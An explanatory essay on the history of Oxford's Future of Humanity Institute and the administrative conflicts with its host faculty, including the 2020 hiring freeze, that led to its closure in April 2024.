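# Why Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024

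## What the Future of Humanity Institute was and who governed it

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and led it until Oxford closed it on 16 April 2024. In a notice on FHI's website, the staff blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. The university has said almost nothing in public about its reasons.

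FHI's researchers came from philosophy, mathematics, computer science and economics, and studied humanity's long-term prospects. Their central topic was existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential. This was hardly an academic subject in 2005, and FHI spent much of its early effort making it one. The institute also had close ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at FHI, helped start the movement. Many effective altruists later came to share Ord's view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. This view, called longtermism, draws a good deal on Bostrom's writing.

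FHI was also early to work on AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. The institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), traces this interest to a book on existential risk that Bostrom began in 2009. The chapter on AI kept growing until it became a separate book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. Meanwhile FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, and in 2017 it opened a programme on AI governance that grew into its largest team. Dozens of its former staff now work at leading AI companies, in think tanks and in government agencies.

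### James Martin's gift

The first money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had turned to philanthropy and writing about the future. Bostrom was then a postdoctoral fellow in the faculty. According to the journalist Tom Ough's magazine article *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (November 2024), Bostrom heard from another philosopher, Julian Savulescu, that Martin meant to pay for research on the future at Oxford, and made his case to the university's development office. In FHI lore, Bostrom also sat next to Martin at a donors' dinner and won him over. Ough concedes in a longer account, *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), that the dinner story is second-hand, since Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner was which and Martin died in 2013.

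The gift itself is better documented. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, at the time the largest benefaction in its history. The money created what is now the Oxford Martin School, which supports interdisciplinary research across the university. A small part went to FHI as a seed grant, enough to pay a few people for three years. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* puts the founding in June 2005. Sandberg came for his interview that July and started work the following January. In these early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom and shared offices with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, another Oxford research centre.

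FHI began as a three-year project with no endowment. Sandberg lists the money that kept it going afterwards. The Martin School paid £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, then another £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014 for a programme on future technology, to which a private donor added £225,000. Amlin, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), paid £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 for joint research on the risks of insurers all relying on the same catastrophe models. Private individuals gave £760,000 before 2016. Sandberg puts the split for 2005 to 2016 at 60% from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors.

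These sums come to a little over £4 million, or roughly £400,000 a year. The percentages appear to leave out competitive research grants. The European Union funded FHI's first major project, on the ethics of human enhancement, from 2006 to 2008, and in 2015 FHI researchers won $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. Including the 2015 grant alone would lower the Martin School's share to about half. Even so, FHI's money in its first decade came mostly through another part of Oxford, from a donor who spoke up for it whenever he visited. By the end of 2014, Martin had died and the school's two main grants had ended.

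Much of the early funding also required staff to do particular work. Sandberg recalls that they sometimes took on less relevant research to pay the bills, and that they felt strong pressure to write papers other academics would recognise. Between November 2005 and July 2007, they wrote 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and book chapters, which a faculty could readily count as academic output. The pressure eased only after *Superintelligence*, when the institute began to receive large, flexible grants, especially from the foundation Open Philanthropy.

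### An institute inside a faculty

FHI was part of the University of Oxford, which defines itself in its statutes as a corporation. FHI had its own name, director, website and donors, but it was not an independent organisation. Its staff were university employees, and its donors, including members of the public giving small amounts, gave their money to the university for FHI's use.

Under the University of Oxford's *Statute VII* (2002), the University's Council sits above four academic divisions, each managed by a board. Philosophy is one of 26 faculties below the divisions and belongs to the Humanities Division. The statute provides for faculties, sub-faculties and departments, but has no category for research institutes. An organisation chart from the University of Oxford (2024) omits everything below departments. An institute like FHI therefore had no constitutional standing of its own,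 and any freedom it had depended on its host. The same chart places the Oxford Martin School, FHI's first funder, in the Social Sciences Division, so by then the funder and the host answered to different boards.

The University of Oxford's *Council Regulations 17 of 2002* (2002) set out the division of powers. Each divisional board is generally responsible for budgets, space and staffing, but leaves their daily management to the faculties. It approves the faculties' academic appointments, oversees fundraising in its subject area and manages relations with outside funders. A University of Oxford (2025) committee chart also shows a university committee that reviews donations and research funding. This account uses the current text of the regulations, amended as recently as May 2026, and particular clauses may have been different in 2005 or 2020. But the basic arrangement of Council, divisions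 and faculties predates FHI.

After a donor agreed to give FHI a grant, people outside the institute had to approve it. The faculty then handled the grant, because FHI's account was part of the faculty's accounts.

Hiring worked in a similar way. Under *Planning a recruitment*, Oxford's current guidance for managers, whoever wants to hire first writes a business case and gets authorisation from the department or division. There must be enough money to fund the post at the right grade for the whole contract. Oxford's pay staff then grade the job, which fixes the salary band. A selection panel of university staff, sometimes with an outside expert, interviews the candidates and recommends one to the head of department or equivalent.

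A rich donor can satisfy only one of these conditions. If the faculty declines to authorise a post, the institute cannot spend the money given for it. FHI also could not outbid other employers, because its salaries had to fit Oxford's pay scales. Bostrom told Ough about a Yale law graduate who began at FHI as an unpaid intern and then took a junior administrative job that paid "next to nothing", in Bostrom's words, because of university salary rules.

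The faculty also had some influence over who was considered suitable. Faculty staff interviewed Sandberg himself in the faculty's Ryle Room, where he explained neuroscience to them. He got the job, so the panel was willing to accept an unusual candidate. But Sandberg also writes that in the early years FHI's research hires had to do work that made sense to the outside faculty members on appointment panels. This constrained an institute whose purpose was to study questions outside existing disciplines. It was also a normal safeguard, since Oxford was the employer and few universities would let the head of a small unit fill posts in their name without review.

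FHI had little formal say in any of this. Professors and holders of some other university posts and titles automatically become members of a faculty, but ordinary research fellows do not. A faculty or divisional board can admit other researchers on the strength of their work, but those admitted only as "associate" members cannot vote in faculty board elections or sit on the board. One level up, institutes have no seats on the Humanities Board, but the chair and vice-chair of the Philosophy board both do, so if Bostrom had appealed there over the faculty's head, the faculty's two senior officers would have been among the board's members.

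The rules are vaguest about who may close an institute. Divisional boards consider proposals to reorganise the units beneath them and make recommendations to Council, but that clause seems to be meant for faculties and departments. In practice, the faculty hardly needed a closure procedure, because an institute whose staff are all on fixed terms disappears once its host stops renewing their contracts. The regulations require the division to approve reappointments of academic staff, but they list no such requirement for letting a contract run out. FHI's closing notice says that the faculty decided in late 2023 to stop renewing contracts.

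### How FHI worked

The fixed terms were FHI's choice as much as Oxford's. Sandberg explains that dismissing someone from a university post is nearly impossible, so two- or three-year contracts were the only way to take a chance on unusual people. He roughly estimates that about 30% of those hired were offered an extension. He thinks the system also filtered for people who loved the work, since careerists would look for something more secure.

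In exchange, Bostrom tried to give researchers as much uninterrupted time as he could. They had no teaching duties and very few planning meetings, and over the years they felt less pressure to publish in the usual journals. Ough compares the arrangement to a carapace that shielded them from the ordinary demands of academic life. Bostrom protected his own time too. He worked late into the night, colleagues seldom knocked on his door, and by all the accounts Ough gathered, he spent little time on relations with the faculty.

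The paperwork still had to be done, and it fell to the operations staff, who handled hiring, grants, contracts and dealings with the faculty. FHI's freedom depended heavily on how much they could absorb. The model probably also weakened researchers' ties to the faculty. Academics get to know and owe favours to each other through teaching and committee work, and a researcher with no students and a two-year contract had little occasion to do either. The short contracts that let Bostrom try people out also left FHI with few staff whom the faculty would have found hard to remove.

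### Who has told the story

Nearly everything known about how FHI operated within Oxford comes from people who worked there. The fullest account is the final report by Sandberg, who was at FHI from its first months to its last and saw much of what he describes. He was also loyal to the institute and unhappy to see it close. He warns in the preamble that the report is an oral history from some of its members, neither unbiased nor complete. It is most useful for dates, sums of money and the passages where he criticises his own side, but his description of the faculty's conduct is one party's view of a dispute.

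Ough is a friendly outsider who first visited FHI as a young newspaper reporter and wrote about it again for a book on people who try to prevent catastrophes. He interviewed Bostrom, Sandberg and several other former staff, some of whom spoke anonymously, and read at least one important internal document, a critical resignation letter from 2021. His article and book chapter share most of their text, so one can't corroborate the other, and both borrow from Sandberg's report. FHI's closing page links to both, and Bostrom hosts the chapter on his own website with Ough's permission. This suggests Bostrom is comfortable with the chapter, even though it includes a former FHI scholar's complaint about his "autocratic leadership".

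Some of the sharpest criticism of FHI comes from the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. The most important source there is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator who dealt with the university on its behalf and left to run a sister centre in Cambridge. He had no obvious reason to side with the faculty against his old colleagues, so his criticism deserves more weight than equally harsh criticism from a rival. However, it mainly concerns the period before 2020.

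The faculty's version is missing. Chris Timpson, who became the faculty's chair in 2018, declined to comment when Ough approached him, and the only Oxford academics outside FHI who describe the faculty's attitude in Ough's account are anonymous. Local journalists had little to go on beyond FHI's closing notice and Sandberg's report, both of which The Oxford Times quoted. When Ough sent the university a detailed list of questions, it replied with a three-sentence statement it had already issued. The statement said that the university regularly considers how best to organise its research, that a decision to close FHI had followed from this, and that it recognised the institute's contribution to an emerging field. It gives no reason for the decision and does not name the person or committee that made it.

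## Administrative friction as the institute grew, 2005–2019

When Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh joined FHI as an administrator in 2011, his new colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who blocked everything they wanted to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh went to meet the man, whose name he thinks was Tom, and the two began to talk once a month about what FHI wanted and how to get it done. Nearly all of it turned out to be possible. Sometimes FHI had to follow a procedure it had been ignoring, or tell someone who needed to know. Its failure to do so had been making a lot of extra work for Tom. From then on, he regularly worked overtime to help FHI meet deadlines, and he worked on an Easter Monday to sort out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

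Ó hÉigeartaigh is describing his own success here, and nobody from the faculty has confirmed his account. But another former member of the operations staff, who divides the blame for the later breakdown differently, also credits him with careful and difficult work on the relationship. If his account is right, many of FHI's problems in 2011 came from a lack of contact and took little effort to solve. The administrator had the power to approve FHI's plans, and he did so once he heard about them early enough.

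The monthly meeting could not solve every problem. Sandberg writes that senior appointments were "nearly impossible to arrange" when the candidate's home discipline belonged to a different faculty. He adds that FHI could rarely hire anyone without a conventional academic career, which sometimes kept it from hiring people from under-represented groups. He gives no cases, so it is hard to judge whether the faculty had good reasons for rejecting particular candidates. Still, an institute that wanted to mix disciplines was bound to have trouble inside a faculty devoted to one of them, even with a friendly head of administration.

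The improvement also depended heavily on Ó hÉigeartaigh, who stayed at FHI for only four years. He says he "semi-rescued" relations with the faculty and the Oxford Martin School, at least temporarily. He also says that Bostrom was stubborn about a huge range of things, from fonts to expensive cups, and that FHI treated many small administrative questions as battles to win. These disputes took up time on both sides and left FHI with less goodwill when something important came up. Ó hÉigeartaigh suspects that by the later years the two sides were too entrenched for his monthly meetings to have worked.

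### Growth after *Superintelligence*

In 2011 FHI was still a small tenant, but that changed after *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. The European Research Council awarded €2 million for a project on how to make decisions under radical uncertainty. FHI then received money from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. By Sandberg's figures, the foundation gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Much of the 2018 donation, then the largest in the faculty's history, would remain unspent. It was more than three times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had together given FHI in its first decade.

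FHI used the new money to set up a biosafety team, a group on population ethics and the AI governance programme. In 2018 it launched the Research Scholars Programme, which brought in promising young researchers for two years each, and began to fund doctoral students from departments as far apart as law and zoology. Just before the pandemic FHI had about 40 staff, plus a changing group of interns, summer fellows and academic visitors. A floorplan in Sandberg's report shows the office in October 2019, when it was at its most crowded. According to Ough, FHI by then employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

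FHI's short contracts made this growth harder to administer. If 40 people have contracts that last two and a half years on average, 16 contracts run out every year. If 30% of recruits got an extension, as Sandberg roughly estimated, FHI would have had to process about five extensions and hire about 11 new people a year to stay the same size. The real numbers were probably lower, because several senior researchers stayed for a decade or more. But interns, students and visitors needed paperwork too, and every new post had to go through Oxford's full hiring process. A faculty that mostly hires people for long careers doesn't need an office that can handle this much hiring and paperwork all year round.

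Sandberg attributes the unspent money partly to the faculty's "limited" administrative capacity for hiring, and only then to the later freeze. This is a more charitable explanation than hostility, and I expect it explains a good part of the trouble before 2020.

Ough goes further and writes that FHI had become larger than the philosophy faculty that housed it, but he gives no figure for the faculty. Oxford's philosophy faculty is one of the largest in the world, and FHI's 40 people, some of them administrators, almost certainly did not outnumber the rest of it. Ough also writes that FHI attracted more attention and funding than the faculty, which is more plausible, at least for donations.

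In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), a post on his personal website, Sandberg compares Oxford to a coral reef, where institutions have grown on top of one another and left many nooks for colourful fish to hide in. He describes FHI as one of these fish, which grew too big for its hole. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) Has Shut Down (2005–2024)*, a commenter had heard that the friction came largely from the AI governance programme and the Research Scholars Programme, because the university dislikes hiring lots of junior people. This is hearsay, and someone else in the discussion objected that it was only a small part of the story, but it fits the dates, since both programmes began in 2017 or 2018.

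### 308 emails and a SIM card

One of FHI's administrators invented a joke unit of work called "the Oxford". As Sandberg explains, one Oxford is the work of reading and writing 308 emails. FHI needed that many to get one small grant paid into its account within the faculty, after both the funder and the university had approved it. The administrator who handled the grant has since insisted that the number is not an exaggeration.

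At three to five minutes an email, 308 emails take 15 to 26 hours, or about two to three and a half working days. That counts only FHI's time, and the people at the other end had to read and write emails too. Few people would mind this much work for a £13 million grant, but it is absurd for a small one. The waiting may have done more harm than the work, because FHI could not start spending until the money was in its account.

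The joke is weaker evidence about who was to blame. Neither Sandberg nor the administrator says when this happened, how large the grant was or what the emails were about. The faculty may have asked needless questions, FHI may have sent incomplete paperwork, or the accounting system may have been bad. People also tend to joke about their worst case, so the typical grant was probably less trouble. The story does establish that a good deal could still go wrong inside the faculty after the university had approved a grant.

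FHI coped by recruiting very able operations staff and relying on them to work extremely hard. In a statement that Sandberg reproduces, Bostrom praises a colleague who worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks, and says that even FHI's researchers probably never fully appreciated the operations work. He means this as a tribute, but it also describes a management problem, because if researchers did not notice the problems caused by a late form or a skipped procedure, they had little reason to change their habits. Ó hÉigeartaigh disliked this culture, and it contributed to his decision to leave. He thought FHI praised people for overworking when it should have fixed what was making them overwork. A later member of the operations staff, much more critical of Oxford than he is, writes that the sacrifices damaged some colleagues' health, family lives and careers.

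The faculty and the university also had complaints about FHI. Ough reports that Oxford criticised FHI staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card to make a guest's visit to England easier and then failed to cancel it, so the faculty ended up paying the monthly charges.

The rules had ordinary purposes, though people who worried about human extinction understandably had little patience for such minor matters. A university needs access to its employees' work correspondence, for example to answer freedom of information requests, and has a duty of care towards staff it sends abroad. The SIM card cost little, but someone in the faculty presumably had to find out what the charge was for and get it stopped. FHI's short cuts often saved its own staff time by making work for someone else, as Tom had already found before 2011.

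People at FHI had similar stories about Oxford. The commenter who passed on the gossip about junior staff had also heard that FHI had been ordered to remove its plants because the university could not commit to watering them. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks Oxford behaved very badly at some points, and he compares the relationship to a failing marriage, in which each side eventually sees everything the other does in the worst light. This would explain why people still remembered a grievance over a SIM card years later.

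The faculty's list of complaints may well be incomplete, and its officers may have had more serious ones that nobody has disclosed. Ough does not identify the person who told him about the SIM card, and he describes the incident as representative.

### What counted as good work

FHI and the faculty also disagreed about what FHI was for, and better paperwork would not have settled that. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued widely cited, peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

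The difference mattered less in FHI's early years, because its researchers also wrote conventional papers of a kind that Oxford's philosophers recognised. Open Philanthropy's funding later freed FHI from that work. FHI could then ignore academic fashion, as it was meant to, but it had less to show that its host faculty respected.

The faculty and FHI also hired on different principles. Bostrom told Ough, in caricature, that the faculty appoints someone to teach ancient philosophy and, when that person retires 40 years later, appoints someone else to teach ancient philosophy. FHI wanted to hire quickly and change direction as its research did. The caricature has a fair amount of truth, but a faculty with undergraduates needs someone to teach Aristotle every year, while FHI had no teaching to cover and could be more flexible. The faculty's slower pace harmed FHI, and a former member of Bostrom's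 team told Ough that it once lost the institute a new recruit.

Ough also connects FHI's impatience with Bostrom's paper on "astronomical waste", in which Bostrom argues that the future could contain so much happiness that any delay in reaching it is an enormous loss. But Bostrom concludes there that reducing existential risk matters far more than speed. Someone who accepts that conclusion would be impatient with Oxford only to the extent that FHI's work reduced the risk. FHI's staff believed that it did, but there is little sign that the faculty agreed or had much occasion to consider the question.

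How the philosophers saw FHI is harder to establish. An anonymous Oxford academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for it", but that is an outsider's impression. One former FHI employee wondered whether they were jealous, but offered no evidence. A comparison with the Global Priorities Institute is more useful, because it worked on related big-picture questions within the same faculty and outlasted FHI there. Ough describes it as less zany and more academically legible. The faculty apparently tolerated research on such questions when it took a form philosophers were used to.

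Oxford also claimed credit for FHI's ideas when it had a use for them. The UK's public funding bodies periodically run the Research Excellence Framework (REF), in which expert panels grade university research by subject. The results help determine how the government distributes around £2 billion a year. In the 2021 round, published research counted for 60% of the grade, impact outside academia for 25% and the research environment for 15%. Universities had to submit short case studies to show impact.

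One of these was Oxford's *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance*, based largely on *Superintelligence*. Oxford submitted the case under Philosophy, even though much of the research was closer to computer science or politics. The case names eight researchers, all from FHI, as staff of the submitting unit. It doesn't show who in the faculty wrote or approved it, and FHI staff probably supplied much of the material, but Oxford presented FHI's work in a national assessment as an achievement of its philosophers.

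The University of Oxford reported that *Superintelligence* had sold more than 250,000 copies and been translated into 31 languages. It described FHI researchers' evidence to parliamentary committees and their work with Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It also quoted Open Philanthropy, which called FHI an "invaluable pioneer and thought partner". Universities write such cases to get a high grade, and Open Philanthropy was not a neutral judge, because it had given FHI almost £15 million. Even so, the sales and the parliamentary evidence are substantial.

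The case study supports Bowerman's distinction fairly well. Of the six works Oxford cited as the underlying research, only one was a journal article. The others were *Superintelligence*, a book chapter, two conference papers and a report. So FHI's kind of work had official value at Oxford, and a quarter of the REF grade depended on impact of this sort. But the reward came once every several years and went to the university as a whole, while the faculty's administrators had to deal with FHI every week. The testimonial dates from October 2020, the year the faculty began to restrict FHI's hiring.

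### The new chair

Several former staff told Ough that relations got worse after Chris Timpson became chair of the faculty in 2018. They were in a position to notice a change, but their accounts give only FHI's side, and Timpson declined to comment. The timing is also weak evidence that he was the cause, because in the same year FHI received its £13.3 million grant, started the Research Scholars Programme and began funding doctoral students. Any chair who took over then would have faced a larger and more demanding institute than the previous chair did. The available testimony isn't enough to tell whether Timpson was stricter than his predecessor or just happened to be chair when the faculty could no longer keep up with FHI's growth.

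Most of what former staff say about this period is hindsight, but Sandberg reprints a poem about FHI at Oxford that Bostrom wrote in 2018. It begins with a "big creaky wheel" that takes a thousand years to turn, and thousands of meetings, emails and rules that keep things from changing. It then becomes almost affectionate, as Bostrom writes that in all this "magisterial inefficiency" there are hiding places where fragile weeds can bloom, and that FHI is one of them. He evidently still thought that Oxford's bureaucracy sheltered the institute as well as obstructing it.

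A year later FHI had about 40 staff and had received the largest donation in the faculty's history, and it could no longer go unnoticed. Bostrom told Ough that he wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when Oxford was introducing rules and procedures that he believes served only "to throw sand into the gears".

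## The hiring and fundraising freeze, 2020–2022

In late 2020 FHI learned that it could no longer hire staff or take on new research scholars. Ough reports that the news shocked the institute. A fundraising freeze came in the same period. Most of the staff were on short contracts, so the institute soon began to shrink.

### What the faculty froze and when

Nobody has published the terms of the freeze, so the best evidence of its scope is what people at FHI could and couldn't do afterwards. A researcher who described the effects on the EA Forum had received a job offer in late 2020, worked at FHI from October 2021 to January 2023, and was probably one of the last people to join. But the Research Scholars Programme could not recruit a new cohort when it tried in January 2021. The faculty seems to have honoured offers that FHI had already made and blocked new ones. This would explain why some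 forum users date the freeze to 2021, when new colleagues stopped arriving, while Sandberg says it started in 2020.

Ough writes that the hiring freeze was occasionally relaxed "on a negotiated basis", but he doesn't say how many posts FHI gained this way or what it had to promise in return.

Bostrom remembers the trouble starting before the freeze. The new rules he complained about to Ough date from 2019 or 2020, so the freeze may have been the harshest of several restrictions. He gave no examples, and it is unclear whether he meant rules aimed at FHI or rules for every unit in the faculty.

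The sources also disagree about who imposed the freeze. Sandberg and FHI's closing notice attribute it to the faculty, while Ough attributes it to the university, which may be shorthand. Sandberg is the better witness because he worked under the arrangement, and the faculty could stop most hiring just by withholding approval. The available testimony doesn't show whether the Humanities Division or the central administration agreed to the freeze or asked for it.

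### Possible reasons

Just after FHI closed, the philosophy blog Daily Nous pointed out that the faculty had not publicly explained the freeze. No explanation seems to have surfaced since.

The pandemic could account for a pause in hiring in 2020, but not for a freeze that lasted for years at one institute. A commenter on the EA Forum argued that Covid had stopped hiring across Oxford, not just at FHI. The researcher who joined in 2021 replied that the Global Priorities Institute, which was in the same faculty and shared some of the same funders, went on recruiting long after FHI had to stop. FHI also relied heavily on philanthropic money, so freezing its posts would have saved the university little money.

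The closest thing to a stated reason is a claim in an anonymous post on the forum in March 2023 that the faculty had barred FHI from hiring until it resolved its administrative problems. The author seems to have known FHI well but was arguing that Bostrom should step down as director, and nobody from the faculty has confirmed the claim. If the claim is true, the freeze began as a sanction that FHI could have ended by fixing those problems. The negotiated exceptions fit this reading fairly well, since a faculty that had already decided to close FHI would have had little reason to grant any.

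Every former staff member Ough spoke to believed that Oxford designed the freeze and the measures around it to stifle their work. I don't think their agreement is strong evidence, because they had been through the same experience together and saw the effects of the faculty's decisions rather than the discussions behind them. An overworked faculty office would also have wanted to stop both hiring and fundraising, because every new post and grant made work for it, as the 308 emails over one small grant had shown. The faculty's correspondence with Bostrom from 2020 might show whether it acted out of hostility or overload, but it isn't public.

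According to the researcher who joined in 2021, the faculty formally reviewed FHI in early 2022 and staff received an email about it, but the researcher never heard the outcome. In the forum discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a commenter recalls being consulted for what was probably the same review, which covered FHI's position within Oxford and its options. The commenter describes relations with the faculty and university as "already highly dysfunctional" at the time, and places the review before the controversy over Bostrom's old email in January 2023.

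### How the institute shrank

FHI was much more vulnerable to a hiring freeze than a department of tenured professors, who mostly leave when they retire or find a better job. FHI's *Senior Research Scholar* advert, for instance, offered a 24-month contract with the faculty at £32,236 to £36,609 a year.

If such a contract ended in the spring of 2021, the scholar had to leave unless the faculty agreed to an extension. FHI then needed new authorisation to fill the post, which it usually couldn't get under the freeze, so the grant money for the salary went unspent.

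Rough figures from before the pandemic indicate how fast FHI could shrink. If 16 contracts ended each year and FHI could extend five, it would lose 11 people a year and fall from 40 staff to 18 in two years. If the faculty refused all extensions, only eight would be left. The real decline was less regular. Sandberg, Ord and the engineer Eric Drexler stayed to the end, so the faculty presumably went on renewing some contracts, while other people resigned before theirs ran out.

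Ough reports that by June 2022 FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level, though he gives no number for either year. Part of the fall came from FHI's largest team leaving as a group in 2021, rather than from contracts running out.

Losing staff also made it harder to keep those who remained. The researcher who joined in 2021 worked full-time for only about three months before going part-time to work for an organisation with a clearer strategy. The online biosecurity seminar the researcher had been running then stopped. In mid-2022 the researcher's line manager left, and nobody took over. The regular calls at which staff presented their work seem to have gradually stopped too. In more than a year, the researcher communicated with Bostrom only in one group call and one or two email threads, although their offices were twenty feet apart. The researcher couldn't tell whether Bostrom was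 unwilling or unable to act as director.

This account comes from one former researcher, who admits that readers might discount it as the view of a disgruntled ex-employee. The same researcher also describes a handful of people working with great academic freedom and very little pressure to publish. Research continued while the organisation was falling apart. Sandberg and Ord still ran a weekly discussion that drew between four and 15 people, and FHI started a programme on digital minds, led by the philosopher Robert Long, to study what it would mean for ethics and policy if AI systems were sentient. In 2021 FHI researchers helped write a report on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks.

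The freeze was hardest on the operations staff, who had to negotiate every exception to it and couldn't easily replace colleagues who left. Tanya Singh had arrived in 2017 and held several senior operations roles, and Bostrom praised her for working 21 or 22 hours a day. After she left in June 2022, the faculty seconded a part-time administrator, who covered a fraction of her hours. According to the researcher who joined in 2021, the faculty was providing all the practical support by the end, including the paperwork for the researcher's own resignation.

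If the faculty imposed the freeze to get FHI's administration under control, the outcome was odd, because FHI needed experienced administrators to fix its problems and the freeze made them harder to hire and keep. But the faculty may have concluded that more FHI staff would only produce more friction, and that the faculty's own administrator would at least follow the rules.

### Money FHI could not spend

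FHI was not short of money. It had received more than $20 million from Open Philanthropy alone by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute* page. A large part of the £13.3 million grant from 2018 went unspent.

FHI did not have the whole £13.3 million at the start. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) describes a donation of "up to" that amount, with £6 million committed up front and further funds earmarked for recruiting staff. Open Philanthropy gives a similar total, £13.4 million over three years. It had firmly committed $12.3 million of this, about £9 million at the exchange rate of the time, and the rest depended on successful hiring. "Unspent" may therefore refer both to money in FHI's account and to money that Open Philanthropy never paid.

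A commenter on the EA Forum estimated that FHI had at least £10 million in hand in 2020, based on Sandberg's account of the grants, which doesn't say how much was unspent. The estimate looks high, because FHI had by then been paying a growing staff for two years and the firm commitment in 2018 was already below £10 million, though other grants could have made up some of the difference. Even half the estimated sum would have covered nearly 70 two-year contracts at the top of the scholars' pay band, before pensions and other employer's costs. It is unclear what happened to the money.

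The fundraising freeze is harder to explain, because grants kept appearing. Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's partner foundation, lists an award of $3.1 million over two years for FHI's programmes for early-career researchers, payable through the university. The researcher who joined in 2021 dates the award to April of that year, several months into the freeze, and adds that the Research Scholars Programme had still not brought on anyone new. Perhaps the faculty made an exception for the grant because it continued earlier support, or perhaps Open Philanthropy approved it and Oxford never took the money.

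Another grant bypassed Oxford. In November 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended $400,000 for FHI's administrative and operational expenses, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute* entry. The money went through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity that housed several EA organisations. This was a sensible way to get help for an institute that could barely hire administrators through its own faculty. But it also meant that an outside charity was now paying some of a university institute's running costs, which would hardly have reassured a faculty already worried about FHI's administration.

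### Forecasting and AI governance

During the first wave of Covid, the FHI researcher Jan Kulveit led a project called Epidemic Forecasting. By Sandberg's account, it prepared analysis for officials from several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. Kulveit wanted to expand it to produce medium-range forecasts for the whole world and warn of a possible second wave, and a philanthropic funder offered the money. According to Ough, the university found the grant too bureaucratically difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

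In his book, Ough writes that FHI's staff believed the bureaucratic delays led to deaths. This is possible, but the forecasts would have saved lives only if they had been better than what governments already had and if officials had acted on them. Kulveit made the more modest claim to Ough that academia processed grants too slowly for the crisis, and he worried that the same would be true of other risks FHI studied.

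The dates also make it doubtful that the freeze was to blame. A project meant to warn of a second wave needed its money by about the summer of 2020, and Ough puts the freeze in late 2020. Some of the restrictions may have begun earlier than he thinks, but more likely this was the ordinary friction FHI had complained about for years. A faculty of philosophy had probably never needed to hire a team of software engineers within weeks, and few university departments could have done it.

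The departure of the AI governance team is much more closely connected to the faculty's restrictions. The team left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Sandberg says it left to escape bureaucratic restrictions imposed by the faculty's administration. GovAI was more diplomatic in its 2021 annual report, but named greater flexibility in hiring and fundraising as an important result of the move. GovAI was soon considering an annual conference and research prizes.

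FHI had always intended some of its projects to leave. Sandberg describes its usual method as developing a neglected topic until it could continue independently, then moving on to another. AI governance was well established by 2021, and the team working on it might have left within a few years anyway. Normally, FHI would have counted the departure as a success and used the space and money to start something else. The freeze allowed it to do this only on a small scale, so losing the team left it much weaker.

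GovAI lost its place in Oxford and did well without it, which gives some support to Bostrom's wish that he had closed FHI in 2019 or 2020. His staff could have left in much the same way while FHI was at its peak and had an enthusiastic funder, and avoided several years of decline. But the wish relies heavily on hindsight. In 2019 he would have been closing a successful institute a year after its biggest grant, and he would have had to explain to the donor why he could not just learn to work with the faculty. The AI governance team also had an established subject and a clear purpose when it left, so it is less obvious who would have taken in researchers whose work fitted no existing organisation.

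### The vice-chancellor and the resignation letter

FHI wanted more autonomy from the faculty, so it asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to make the case directly to the vice-chancellor, who runs the university. Staff told Ough that this "did not go down well with Oxford".

Ough is the only source for this episode. He places it between the failed forecasting grant and the summer of 2021, but doesn't say who approached the vice-chancellor, what they asked for or how the vice-chancellor replied. The plan made some sense for FHI, because it could expect little from an appeal through the usual channels and Open Philanthropy had an obvious interest in seeing its money spent.

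The plan was also likely to backfire. The faculty's officers would have seen FHI bringing in a rich donor to complain about them to their superiors. Senior administrators also have reason to be wary of a donor who wants a say in how the university governs an institute, even if they would like more of the donor's money. And if the faculty's real complaint was that FHI ignored procedures, the approach gave it another example.

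The second episode began inside FHI in August 2021, when Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who had led the Research Scholars Programme since its launch, resigned. He addressed his resignation letter to Bostrom and shared it with FHI's staff and some of its allies. Ough, who has read the letter, describes it as gentle in tone and serious in substance. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and was disinclined to put effort into communicating with his staff. He also wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university, and that this had harmed the institute.

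The researcher who joined that autumn quotes a phrase from what is evidently the same letter. According to the letter, FHI could neither hire nor raise funds because of the "unreasonably bad relationship with the faculty".

Cotton-Barratt's letter is some of the best evidence about the freeze. He wrote it during the freeze, before anyone at FHI had a closure to explain, and addressed it to people who could contradict him. He had a grievance because his programme depended on regular new cohorts, which the freeze had stopped. But that grievance could as easily have led him to blame the faculty, and he spent much of the letter on his own director's conduct. The quoted phrase does not make clear how much he blamed Bostrom for the bad relationship.

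The letter then reached the faculty. Ough says that Cotton-Barratt wasn't responsible for this and that it dismayed FHI's staff, but he doesn't say who passed the letter on. Bostrom told him that the letter was well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", and that it came from an effective altruist culture of extreme openness. Bostrom said it "set us back administratively by about a year".

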